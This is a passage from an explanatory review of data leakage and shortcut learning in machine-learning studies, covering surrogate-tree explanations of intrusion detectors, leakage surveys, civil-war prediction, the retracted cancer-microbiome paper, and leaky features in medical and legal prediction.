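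A false-alarm rate also can't be calculated, because none of the seven models was known to be sound. The rate matters because an expert has to interpret every tree, and a tree from a good detector can look suspicious too. The Heartbleed tree, for example, identified password-guessing attacks on FTP and SSH servers by their port numbers, 21 and 22, which Jacobs and colleagues call a likely shortcut. But those are the standard ports for the two services, so most attacks on them do go there. Relying on the port is a problem only if the model can't tell an attack from an ordinary login. Measuring how often experts raise false alarms would require giving them trees from sound and flawed models without telling them which was which.

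The four cases described in full are convincing mainly because of the follow-up experiments. The altered bytes, the new Heartbleed flows, the retraining without TTL and the slower botnet all tested the models directly. The trees provided a short list of features to check, which is useful when there are 4,480 of them.

### Trees for other intrusion detectors

Later users of Trustee have had mixed results. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied it to four detectors, including Kitsune on the same Mirai recording. Their tree for Kitsune had 133,377 nodes and a fidelity of 0.786, compared with 0.99 in the original study. Pruning it to ten branches lowered fidelity to 0.721. The tree split first on the correlation between the sizes of packets that two machines exchanged, whereas Jacobs and colleagues' tree used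 only packet counts. The different samples may explain the discrepancy, since Jacobs and colleagues used equal numbers of benign and anomalous packets.

For two other detectors, HorusEye and HELAD, fidelity, measured by R-squared, was zero or negative on both Mirai and CIC-IDS-2017. R-squared is negative when a tree's predictions are worse than always giving the average output. Such a tree is useless as an explanation, but the fidelity score makes the failure obvious.

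Kumar and Thing also compared the trees with SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They conclude that the trees and SHAP disagree for two of the three detectors on which they could run both. This result is hard to interpret because agreement was highest for HorusEye, whose tree did not imitate it at all. Also, they report an average agreement of 0.167 for Kitsune, but the three scores they list (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.37, about the same as HorusEye's 0.381.

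A bachelor thesis from Leiden University, Fu's *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (2026), has a more informative case. Fu trained a neural network to detect attacks on the internal network of a car, using windows of 64 consecutive messages. The network caught 99.5% of the attack windows in which someone abused the car's diagnostic protocol. Fu then extracted a tree with 95 nodes and a pruned version with a single split:

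| | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 95 | 3 |
| Agreement with the network on 10,000 test windows | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Diagnostic-attack windows missed, out of 141 that the network flagged | 1 | 141 |

The pruned tree's only rule was that a very short gap between repeated messages means an attack. The full tree had a second important rule, which labelled a window as an attack if it contained any message from can9, one of the car's ten interfaces. This rule matched 147 windows, 140 of which were diagnostic attacks.

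The can9 rule applied to fewer than 2% of windows, so pruning removed it, and overall fidelity rose slightly. Someone choosing between the trees on fidelity would have picked the pruned one, which no longer showed the shortcut. Measuring fidelity separately for each type of attack would have revealed the problem.

Fu also applied SHAP to the neural network. Of 82 features, can9 ranked first in importance on the 147 windows, but 58th or lower on the windows that the timing rule sorted. This is decent evidence that the network used can9 too, and that the can9 rule wasn't just an accident of the tree. Fu leaves the obvious next experiment, retraining without can9, to future work. It is also unclear how bad the shortcut is. If diagnostic messages normally enter this car through can9, the rule might work well for the same model of car and fail on others.

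### Did anyone repair the datasets?

Researchers have partly repaired CIC-IDS-2017, which had more problems than Trustee revealed. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) lists duplicated and miscalculated features, wrongly detected protocols, and errors in the labels and the simulated attacks. Several of these problems came from CICFlowMeter, the software that turned the recorded packets into features. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), researchers have since repaired or rewritten this software and run it again on the original packets, producing two corrected versions of the dataset, Improved CIC-IDS2017 and LYCOS-IDS2017.

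The packets haven't changed, though. New software can't add a second way of carrying out Heartbleed to them, and a model that uses packet headers directly, as nPrintML does, would still pick up the same TTL bits.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) started from the improved version of the dataset, dropped the addresses, ports and timestamps, and then removed another 384,774 flows, 18% of the total, nearly all of them exact duplicates. Only 11 Heartbleed flows remained, too few to use. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on benign traffic, four detectors still caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had seen in training. Zaro considers this an upper bound, because a random split can put flows from one attack session in both the training and test sets.

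When Zaro left one family of attacks out of training at a time, average detection of the missing family was 76% for a random forest, 40% for another tree-based model, and 26% and 23% for two neural networks. These results may reflect real differences between attacks rather than a fault in the data, since guessing passwords is different from flooding a server. The Heartbleed test was stronger evidence of a fault in the data, because the attack was the same and only a detail had changed. But Zaro's results do mean that a near-perfect score on the corrected data is no sign that a detector will catch new kinds of attack.

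The original version of CIC-IDS-2017 still seems to be in use. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it the most widely used modern benchmark for intrusion detection and gives its size as about 2.8 million flows. *UNAD+* (2026) chose it for its realism and gives about 3 million. Both figures are well above the 2.1 million flows that Zaro had before removing duplicates. Yet warning signs have been public since at least 2023, when *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* noted that simple models such as decision trees can separate the malicious flows perfectly.

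The VPN dataset is also still in use. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched it and 18 other traffic datasets for shortcuts. They divided the VPN traffic into 13 classes and took header and payload bytes from each packet separately, which should avoid the misalignment. An ordinary decision tree classified 91.3% of flows correctly, compared with 88.5% for a large pre-trained network. When they blanked out the addresses and ports, the tree's accuracy fell to 85.9% and the network's to 83.1%, so both models had relied on these identifiers for some of their accuracy.

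Wang and colleagues object that Trustee's findings depend on the particular model and explanation tool, so their own method, BiasSeeker, uses neither. It scores each packet field $X$ by its adjusted mutual information with the label $Y$:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, $\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]$ is the value expected by chance, and $H$ is the total uncertainty in the field or the label. A score near 0 means the field and the label are no more associated than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means each determines the other. An expert then reviews the highest-scoring fields and decides which are suspicious.

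If two fields were equally informative, this would show both, while a tree might show only one. But it evaluates each field alone, so it can miss a cue that works only in combination with another.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) proposes replacing the data instead of patching it. Researchers train a model on traffic that the platform collects from several real networks, then use explanation tools on the model to decide what to collect next. If a detector had been trained on only one form of Heartbleed, they would record the attack in other forms and retrain the detector.

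## How common is leakage in science, and which kinds could a surrogate show?

The largest count of leakage in published research comes from combining reviews of how researchers in many fields use machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected the reviews that reported errors in a preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The 2023 journal article counted 294 papers in 17 fields, from 22 reviews. The list is now on a Princeton University web page with the same title as the preprint. As of its last update in May 2024, it has 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers, and every review describes some form of leakage. That seems to be the latest total, and Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, still cites it.

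### Why the totals are not rates

For 20 of the 41 reviews, the online list also gives the number of papers examined. Together, these 20 reviews found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. That figure doesn't measure how common leakage is across all machine learning papers in science, because a review that found no errors wouldn't be on the list. The list gives no such number for the other 21 reviews, and seven of them criticise a single paper, which somebody presumably chose because it looked suspicious. The reviewers also looked for different things, which may partly explain why the shares range from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

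Other errors make the total too low. Most reviewers read only the text of the papers, so they missed mistakes visible only in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call their total a lower bound, and they say that it is not a systematic review of a coherent sample. Even the lower bound needs some care, because 648 is the sum of the 41 rows and may count a paper twice if two reviews criticised it.

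Reviews that start from a defined set of papers give better estimates of how common leakage is, though each covers only one topic. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 studies on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and found leakage in about 65% of them. In 41 studies, pieces of one person's recording could fall in both the training and test sets. In 34, the researchers had used the whole dataset to choose features, and 14 studies had both problems. Median accuracy was 97% in the studies with leakage and 86% in those without.

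van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, checked a meta-analysis on predicting whether treatment for depression will work. Twenty of its brain-scan studies (45%) and five of its studies using clinical data (38%) described procedures consistent with leakage. Most of the damage is visible in the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a model predicts success for a patient who recovers, divided by the same odds for a patient who doesn't. When they left out the suspect studies, the average fell from about 12.6 to 7.5 for brain scans and from about 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data. Brain scans still came out ahead, but less convincingly.

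The rate was lower in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, which rated 27 of 44 studies as low risk and six as high. It rated the other 11 as moderate, mostly because their descriptions were too vague to judge. The review also reports that the share of studies with high-risk methods fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure is based on only three studies, two of them high risk.

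### Which kinds leave a trace

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types. They don't discuss surrogates, so the last column of this table is inferred from how surrogates work. The inference assumes that the surrogate is a small tree or a set of curves fitted to the same features that the original model received.

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong | Could a surrogate show it? |
|---|---|---|
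| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data | No |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill gaps, rescale or oversample before splitting the data | Not normally |
| Feature selection on test data | They use the whole dataset to choose features | No |
| Duplicates | The same record is in the training and test sets | Only if a record number is among the features |
| Illegitimate features | A feature stands in for the outcome | Yes |
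| Temporal leakage | The training data include dates later than the test data | Only if a date is among the features |
| Related records | One person's records are in both the training and test sets | Only if an identifier is among the features |
| Sampling bias | The test cases don't represent the population in the claim | Only if a feature reveals where each case came from |

A surrogate summarises how the features relate to the outputs, but it contains no information about how the researchers scored the model. Suppose a team uses all its patients to pick the 20 most predictive genes out of 10,000, and only then sets some patients aside as a test set. A surrogate tree fitted to the resulting model would show real genes, and a team that had chosen its genes using only the training patients might get a very similar tree.

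Sampling bias can be invisible for a different reason. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism that excluded borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. No feature can reveal this exclusion, because those cases aren't in the data.

When a dataset contains duplicates or related records, a model can recognise a person without an identifier column. Racz and Csukly trained a collection of decision trees to detect schizophrenia from several hundred standard measurements of ten-second pieces of EEG. On one dataset of 28 people, accuracy was 97.5% when pieces from the same person could fall in both the training and test sets, and 64.7% when they couldn't. The measurements had meaningful names, and none was a patient number. The model was probably recognising people from combinations of these measurements. An extracted tree would have shown some of them, and they would have looked like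 plausible signs of schizophrenia.

A small surrogate can't memorise hundreds of individual records, so it should score much worse than a black box that has, and this gap might be an indirect sign of leakage. Roth found a similar pattern when copying test records into the training data. The copies inflated the scores of unrestricted decision trees far more than those of logistic regression, and when copies were most common, the difference in AUC was 0.064. But a large gap between a surrogate and a black box can also mean that the black box has learned something complicated and real, so it is weak evidence of leakage.

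The types that a surrogate can't show also differ greatly in how much they matter. Roth ran leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets, all of them ordinary tables:

| Fault | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the features using all the data | 0.000 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, computed on all the data | +0.021 |
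| Choosing features on all the data, in datasets with many features for their size | +0.018 |
| Ignoring dates when splitting, in data that really change over time | +0.023 |

Neither rescaling nor choosing a model by its test score leaves a trace in a surrogate. Rescaling was harmless here, as in Sharma's comparison, but choosing a model by its test score raised the score in 92% of datasets. Neither Sharma nor Roth measured the effect of illegitimate features, the type of leakage that surrogates are best placed to show, so there is no comparable average for it.

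### How many of the 648 papers could a surrogate have caught?

Princeton University's list names the faults that each review found. The 41 reviews can be sorted by whichever of those faults would be easiest to see in a surrogate:

| Easiest fault to see | Reviews | Affected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate features | 7 | 228 |
| Duplicates, related records, temporal leakage or sampling bias | 17 | 179 |
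| Missing test set, joint preprocessing or feature selection only | 17 | 241 |

So illegitimate features account for at most 35% of the affected papers, and that share depends heavily on one review. It covers 171 papers on predicting court decisions, and 156 of them are on the list. Without it, the share is 72 out of 492, or 15%. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), many of these papers "predicted" the verdict from the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict, and only 12 of the 171 really predicted court decisions. (That would leave 159 papers with a problem, three more than the list has.)

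The list gives faults by review rather than by paper, so 228 is an upper limit on the number of papers that used illegitimate features. Five of the seven reviews also mention other faults. In one of these, on civil-war prediction, only one of the four papers with leakage used illegitimate features, which lowers the limit to 225. The minimum is seven, one paper for each review. The legal papers alone must put the true number well above that, but the list doesn't allow a better estimate.

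For example, 39 of the 228 papers come from a radiology review that lists five different faults. Another 22 come from the review that criticised Kitsune, which covered 30 computer-security papers. The security reviewers looked for ten pitfalls, some of which aren't leakage, such as inaccurate labels and poor baselines. They found at least three of the ten in every paper. The list doesn't make clear how many of the 22 had a feature that gave away the answer.

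A surrogate would probably have missed the faults that reviewers reported in the 241 papers in the last row. But some of those papers may also have used illegitimate features, which a reviewer who only checks whether a paper had a test set wouldn't notice.

### Four papers on predicting civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil-war prediction is the clearest test of how leakage affects a scientific conclusion. Several papers had reported that complex models such as random forests predicted civil war much better than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers from 2016 to May 2021 and found 124. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and used separate training and test data, and complete code and data were available for 12 of them.

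Kapoor and Narayanan read the code for all 12 papers and reran the analyses where they found errors. Four papers, all published in leading journals, had leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers alone.

| Paper | What leaked | Best complex model, reported and corrected | Best logistic regression, reported and corrected |
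|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | Outcomes, through filled-in values | 0.94, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | The same, through reused data | 0.91, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | The same, and later years in the training data | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) | Features that record the war, and later years in the training data | 0.990, 0.974 | 0.987, 0.972 |

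The scores are AUC for the first three papers and accuracy for the last.

Muchlinski and colleagues tested their random forest on 896 cases, only 19 of which were outbreaks of war. More than 95% of the values in this test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. The researchers filled the gaps by running an imputation program on the training and test data together, with the outcomes included. The program therefore tended to fill in values typical of each case's outcome, war or peace, and these values then helped the random forest predict that outcome.

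One variable was agricultural exports as a share of a country's GDP. In the original training data, its recorded values for war and peace overlapped considerably. The filled-in values for war and peace were completely separate, and those for peace lay in a narrow range. A random forest can learn that cases in a narrow range are peaceful, but logistic regression can't, because it gives each feature a single slope. So the error helped the complex model more, at least in the two later papers, where logistic regression's scores hardly changed after the correction.

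Kapoor and Narayanan also reproduced the effect in a simulation with one feature, whose average differed by one standard deviation between war and peace. With complete data, no classifier could be right more than about 69% of the time. The more values they deleted and filled in the way Muchlinski and colleagues had, the higher the measured accuracy rose.

This is joint preprocessing, which made no difference in most of Roth's experiments, probably because rescaling ignores the outcomes. This imputation used them. Replacing categories with their average outcome also uses them, and that did inflate Roth's scores.

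To correct the error, Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps in the test set using only the training data. They caution that even then, a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor test. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues, one of them Wang's, had missed the error. Wang's paper and Colaresi and Mahmood's both reused the filled-in training data. Three of the four failures therefore go back to one research group's imputation, so the four papers are not independent examples.

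The fourth paper had a different problem. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen predicted whether a country was having a civil war in a given year, and their features included other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress there. Kapoor and Narayanan list 17 leaking variables. They removed 13 and replaced the other four, including population and income, with earlier values that the war could not yet have affected.

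The best complex model was ahead of logistic regression by only 0.003 before the correction and 0.002 afterwards, so it is a little misleading to say that its advantage vanished. It is more damaging that none of the corrected models did better than predicting that each country will stay as it was the year before, which is right 97.5% of the time. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had compared their models with always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

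### What a surrogate would have shown

Nobody seems to have fitted surrogates to these four models, so this is a thought experiment. A surrogate would almost certainly have exposed the leakage in Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's model. A tree would probably have put one of the counts of civil wars in progress at the top, and a political scientist would have seen at once that the count revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

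Leakage through the filled-in data is harder for a surrogate to show. Agricultural exports had the highest importance score in Muchlinski and colleagues' random forest, but they are a believable predictor of civil war, so a ranking of features would not have raised suspicion. A logistic regression used as a surrogate would have missed the leak for the same reason that logistic regression benefited less from it. An extracted tree might have used two thresholds close together to separate the peaceful cases. An EBM would probably have shown a narrow dip in risk, like the dip at 323.6 in the curve for the P/F ratio.

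A careful reader might have asked why that particular level of agricultural exports should keep a country peaceful, and traced the dip to the filled-in values. This case is therefore a partial exception to the table of leakage types, since joint preprocessing would have left a trace. But the trace would show only that the imputation had distorted the data. The reader would still have needed to know how the researchers ran the imputation to learn that it had used the outcomes of the test cases. Counting the empty cells in the test set would have been a quicker way to find a problem.

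No surrogate would have revealed that Wang's paper and the one by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had mixed earlier and later years in cross-validation. Even if the year had been a feature, a split on it could have reflected a real change in how common civil wars were. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the effect of this mixing by training Wang's models on data from before 1988 and testing them on later years. The AUC of the best complex model fell from 0.82 to 0.77, while the best logistic regression's fell only from 0.81 to 0.80.

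## How were well-known cases of leakage actually found?

Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in the civil-war papers by reading and rerunning code, without looking at what the models had learned. Other researchers have found leaks by noticing an absurd feature, plotting the raw data, knowing when a hospital fills in its records, or testing a model somewhere new. If people usually see a suspicious feature first, a readable surrogate could expose many leaks early, but if they usually learn of the flaw in another way and look at the features afterwards, a surrogate mostly helps to illustrate it.

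### Blood-pressure drugs that predicted high blood pressure

The simplest case is a hypertension model that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as an example of illegitimate features. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) used health records from more than 1.5 million people in Maine to predict who would develop hypertension within a year. The model's AUC was 0.870 on records from the following year, which were not used in training.

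Ye and colleagues discussed demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness as important predictors. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, checked the full ranking in an appendix and found none of these near the top. Five of the six most important features were common hypertension drugs, such as lisinopril and amlodipine. The model may therefore have been finding people who already had hypertension but had no recorded diagnosis yet.

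The ranking came from the black box, so nobody needed a surrogate here. The appendix had been public for more than two years, so a published list of features helps only once somebody with the right knowledge reads it.

The size of the inflation is unknown. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a corrected AUC. They showed how large such an effect can be with a different model, which predicts which COVID-19 patients will need intensive care. One of its features was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after a patient enters intensive care. Without that feature, AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision from 0.49 to 0.17.

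### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumours

Implausible features also led people to suspect a problem in a much more prominent case. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) reported that different cancers contain distinctive mixtures of microbes. Poore and colleagues searched a public collection of genetic data from tumours for bacterial and viral sequences, then trained models to recognise 33 types of cancer from those sequences. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. Some worked on blood samples, which suggested a new kind of blood test for cancer.

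Abraham Gihawi of the University of East Anglia initially thought the study looked like "an incredible proof of concept", according to The New York Times (2023). Gihawi's team changed its mind after looking closely at which microbes the models used. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, listed the most important one for each of several cancers:

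| Cancer | Most important microbe | Where it is normally found |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenocortical carcinoma | *Hepandensovirus* | Shrimp and other crustaceans |
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents on the sea floor |
| Cervical | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |

The shrimp virus had an importance score of 9,431 in the adrenal model, against 973 for the next microbe. The liver cancer model looked more plausible. Its top feature was *Orthohepadnavirus*, the group that includes hepatitis B, a known cause of that cancer. Someone who checked only the liver model would have been reassured by this feature, although it came from the same data. The liver model was also one of the weaker ones, since only 40% of its positive predictions were right.

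In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) accept that implausible microbes are not a fatal flaw on their own, but these microbes led them to examine the raw data, where they found two errors.

The first problem was that most of the reported microbes weren't in the samples. Nearly all the genetic material in a tumour sample is human, so Poore and colleagues set aside the fragments that matched a human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes. This filter missed millions of human fragments. The database contained no human genome for them to match, and many of its draft bacterial genomes included stretches of human DNA by mistake, so the human fragments matched bacteria. For one bladder tumour, the original data listed 327,985 fragments of *Streptococcus*, but the reanalysis found one. Among the original counts of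 ten or more across 156 bladder samples, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

The second error is closer to leakage than the wrong counts, which need not reveal the type of cancer. Before training, Poore and colleagues normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories. Of 17,625 samples, all but one had a raw count of zero for the shrimp virus. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A decision tree with a single split on this virus could therefore have picked out most of the adrenal tumours, even though none of them contained it.

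Gihawi, Ge and colleagues then tested how well models could do with no microbes. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran the original code. Across 32 types of cancer, the models identified a median of 94% of tumours of the target type and rejected a median of 90% of the others. Fourteen of the models did at least as well as the published ones.

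### Was the second error really leakage?

Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, argue that this experiment doesn't prove leakage. They use a simpler normalisation, the centred log-ratio, which compares each microbe with the rest of its sample:

$$\text{clr}(x_i) = \ln\frac{x_i}{g(x)}$$

Here $x_i$ is microbe $i$'s share of the sample and $g(x)$ is the geometric mean of all the shares. Since zero has no logarithm, researchers first add a tiny amount, such as $10^{-6}$, to every share. An absent microbe then gets the value $\ln(10^{-6}/g(x))$, which depends only on the other microbes.

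Austin and Korem simulated two groups of samples with typical geometric means of 0.018 and 0.0009. The absent microbe's value summarized the rest of the sample. It was about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second, so it separated them perfectly. The calculation for each sample used neither the labels nor any other sample, so it could not have caused leakage.

Austin and Korem applied the same transformation to four microbes that Gihawi, Ge and colleagues had highlighted, and three became associated with tumour type, though one of the three already differed in the raw data. In *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025), Salzberg, who co-wrote the reanalysis, called this a straw man because the reanalysis had described two major errors and had not rested on this observation alone. He stands by all its findings.

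Austin and Korem seem right that an empty feature that becomes predictive after normalisation is a reason to investigate but can have an innocent explanation. Their own explanation may not fit this case, though. The centred log-ratio normally gives each sample its own value, so it doesn't explain why 71 tumours shared one value to nine decimal places. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer had suggested another explanation. The normalisation adjusted for each sample's sequencing centre, and centres were closely linked to cancer types. If so, the shrimp virus may have become an identifier feature for the laboratory.

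The first error doesn't depend on this dispute, and Austin and Korem don't defend the original result. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with all its authors' agreement. The retraction notice, which appears in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), gives as the reason that the conclusions "are no longer supported" and doesn't mention leakage. Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the major conclusions are true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

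By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen had reused its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, who had used the data, withdrew their own paper in *Retraction Note* after an updated analysis failed to reproduce its results. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later extended the recount to 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and again found that many of the original counts were more than 1,000 times too high.

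The strange features came first, but they were as consistent with the wrong explanation as with the right one. A shrimp virus at the top of a list could mean laboratory contamination, a mislabelled genome or faulty normalisation, and only the raw counts could distinguish between them.

### Patient numbers that predicted breast cancer

In the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, contestants had to find breast cancer in mammograms from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had the disease. For each suspicious spot in an image, the organisers supplied 117 unexplained measurements. They also supplied a patient number, which nobody would normally use to diagnose cancer.

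The winning team plotted the patient numbers against the scores of a simple model and saw that the malignant cases were bunched together. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, divided the numbers into ranges:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
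| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more positive cases. The patient number showed which batch a patient came from, and the pattern also held in the competition's test data.

How much this inflated the results depends on the task. In one task, contestants ranked suspicious spots and were scored on how many patients with cancer their model could find while raising few false alarms. Adding the range of the patient number raised the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 on the team's own test split. The maximum is 0.1, so this is like finding 88% of the patients with cancer instead of 83%.

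The other task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. Models without the patient number typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it reached around 1,100. A hospital that believed this result might have stopped checking hundreds of mammograms based on an administrative number.

Deleting the patient number would not have fixed the data. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict the range of the patient number from the 117 measurements, using only benign spots so that signs of cancer could not help the prediction. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. Any good model could therefore partly identify the batch, as Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital, and Perlich and colleagues concluded that every contestant's score was probably too high.

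A small tree fitted to all the columns would very likely have split on the patient number. But a surrogate for a model that used only the 117 measurements could not have shown that number. The measurements were also unexplained, so a reader could not have recognised an implausible one.

### The hole left by a deleted diagnosis

Members of the same team won another competition that year, to find cases of hospital-acquired pneumonia in patient records. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe how its organisers caused a leak while trying to prevent one. The organisers deleted the diagnosis codes for pneumonia from the records. If a patient had no other diagnosis, this left a record that was marked as medical but had no codes. In the test data, every such record was a pneumonia case.

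The team discovered this by exploring the data, but comparing two models could also have exposed it. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 when it treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity, and 0.88 when it treated each number as a separate category. A gain that large from such a small change was suspicious in itself.

An EBM's curve would probably have spiked at zero codes, much as Chen and colleagues found spikes at filled-in values. A reader would then have had to ask why patients without any diagnosis were so likely to have pneumonia.

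The winning entry had an AUC of 0.88, and the leak alone gave about 0.84, slightly more than the runner-up's 0.83. The winning team also reached 0.88 without deliberately coding the leak, because its automatic feature-building software seems to have captured it anyway. Rosset and colleagues consider this the real danger outside competitions, where a model can exploit a leak without the modeller knowing.

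### Diagnoses that arrive after the patient has left

A feature that records the outcome can look sensible, unlike the features and values in the previous leaks, which looked odd once somebody examined them. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, studied models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Many of these models use diagnosis codes from the same stay, but in MIMIC, a widely used public database of hospital records, staff finalise the codes only after discharge. The database's documentation warns against using them in this way.

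To show the effect, Ramadan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on only the codes from 422,534 hospital admissions. Its AUC was 0.976, higher than that of published models that used many more kinds of data. The features with the largest effects included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Brain death predicts death very well, but a doctor can record it only once the outcome is already known.

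Unlike a shrimp virus, these features look plausible. Knowing when the codes enter the record exposed the flaw, and the readable model then made it obvious. The weights also suggested subtler leaks. In another model, a scratched cornea was the 17th most important feature. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that doctors record such a minor injury only when a patient is fairly stable.

They also checked how common the practice is. Of 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, chosen by citations per year, 92 predicted something about the current stay, and 37 of those (40%) used codes from that stay. This count doesn't measure how much the leaky feature raised each study's score. Some codes, such as diabetes, may describe conditions the doctors already knew about.

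*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found many models that "predict" kidney disease from the laboratory values that doctors use to define it. Such a model may be useful for automatic classification, but its score is little evidence that it can predict the disease early. A reader can find this flaw by comparing the model's inputs with the definition of the disease, without needing a fitted model.

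### Court summaries that hint at the verdict

Researchers predicting court decisions can rarely get the documents that parties file before a hearing, so they use published judgments, which judges write after deciding. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) started from this known weakness and measured its effect on predictions of decisions by the UK Employment Tribunal, which rules on disputes between workers and employers.

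The dataset contains 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Each model received a short description of a claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted whether the worker would win, lose or get some other outcome. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the result.

Two specialists in employment law read the 1,128 claims in the test set. At least one of them found that the text gave away the outcome in 289 claims, about a quarter, despite those instructions, which left 839 clean claims. All but one of the standard classifiers had clearly higher macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception used only single words and scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims. Watson and colleagues think it missed the leaks because they are usually phrases, such as "was unfairly dismissed".

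The best linear model used 5,000 three-word phrases, each with a readable weight. A language model marked 200 of them as likely to reveal the outcome, and these were more likely than the rest to have very large weights. For example, "claimant failed to" counted heavily towards a loss.

Another of Watson and colleagues' examples is less convincing. The phrase "unauthorised deduction from" counted heavily towards a win, but an unauthorised deduction from wages is also a type of claim, which a worker names before any hearing. The weight could just mean that workers often win such claims.

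Experts also found the phrases hard to classify. A law professor and a doctoral student independently judged a sample of 30 and agreed on only 73%. The language model agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is not much better than chance. Reading the weights therefore doesn't settle what counts as a leak, even when lawyers are reading features written in ordinary English.

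Watson and colleagues went on to remove the 200 phrases in different ways:

| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original linear model | 0.623 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims | 0.609 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Model trained on only the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| Legal experts who read the same text as the models | About 0.51 |

The 200 phrases were enough to beat the experts, yet removing them hardly hurt the model's performance. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can learn genuine legal patterns without the leaks. That may be partly true, but the experiment can't distinguish genuine patterns from leaks that the list missed. The list probably did miss some, given how poorly the language model agreed with the professor. Similarly, Jacobs and colleagues deleted one suspicious header field after another, and their intrusion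 detector's score barely moved.

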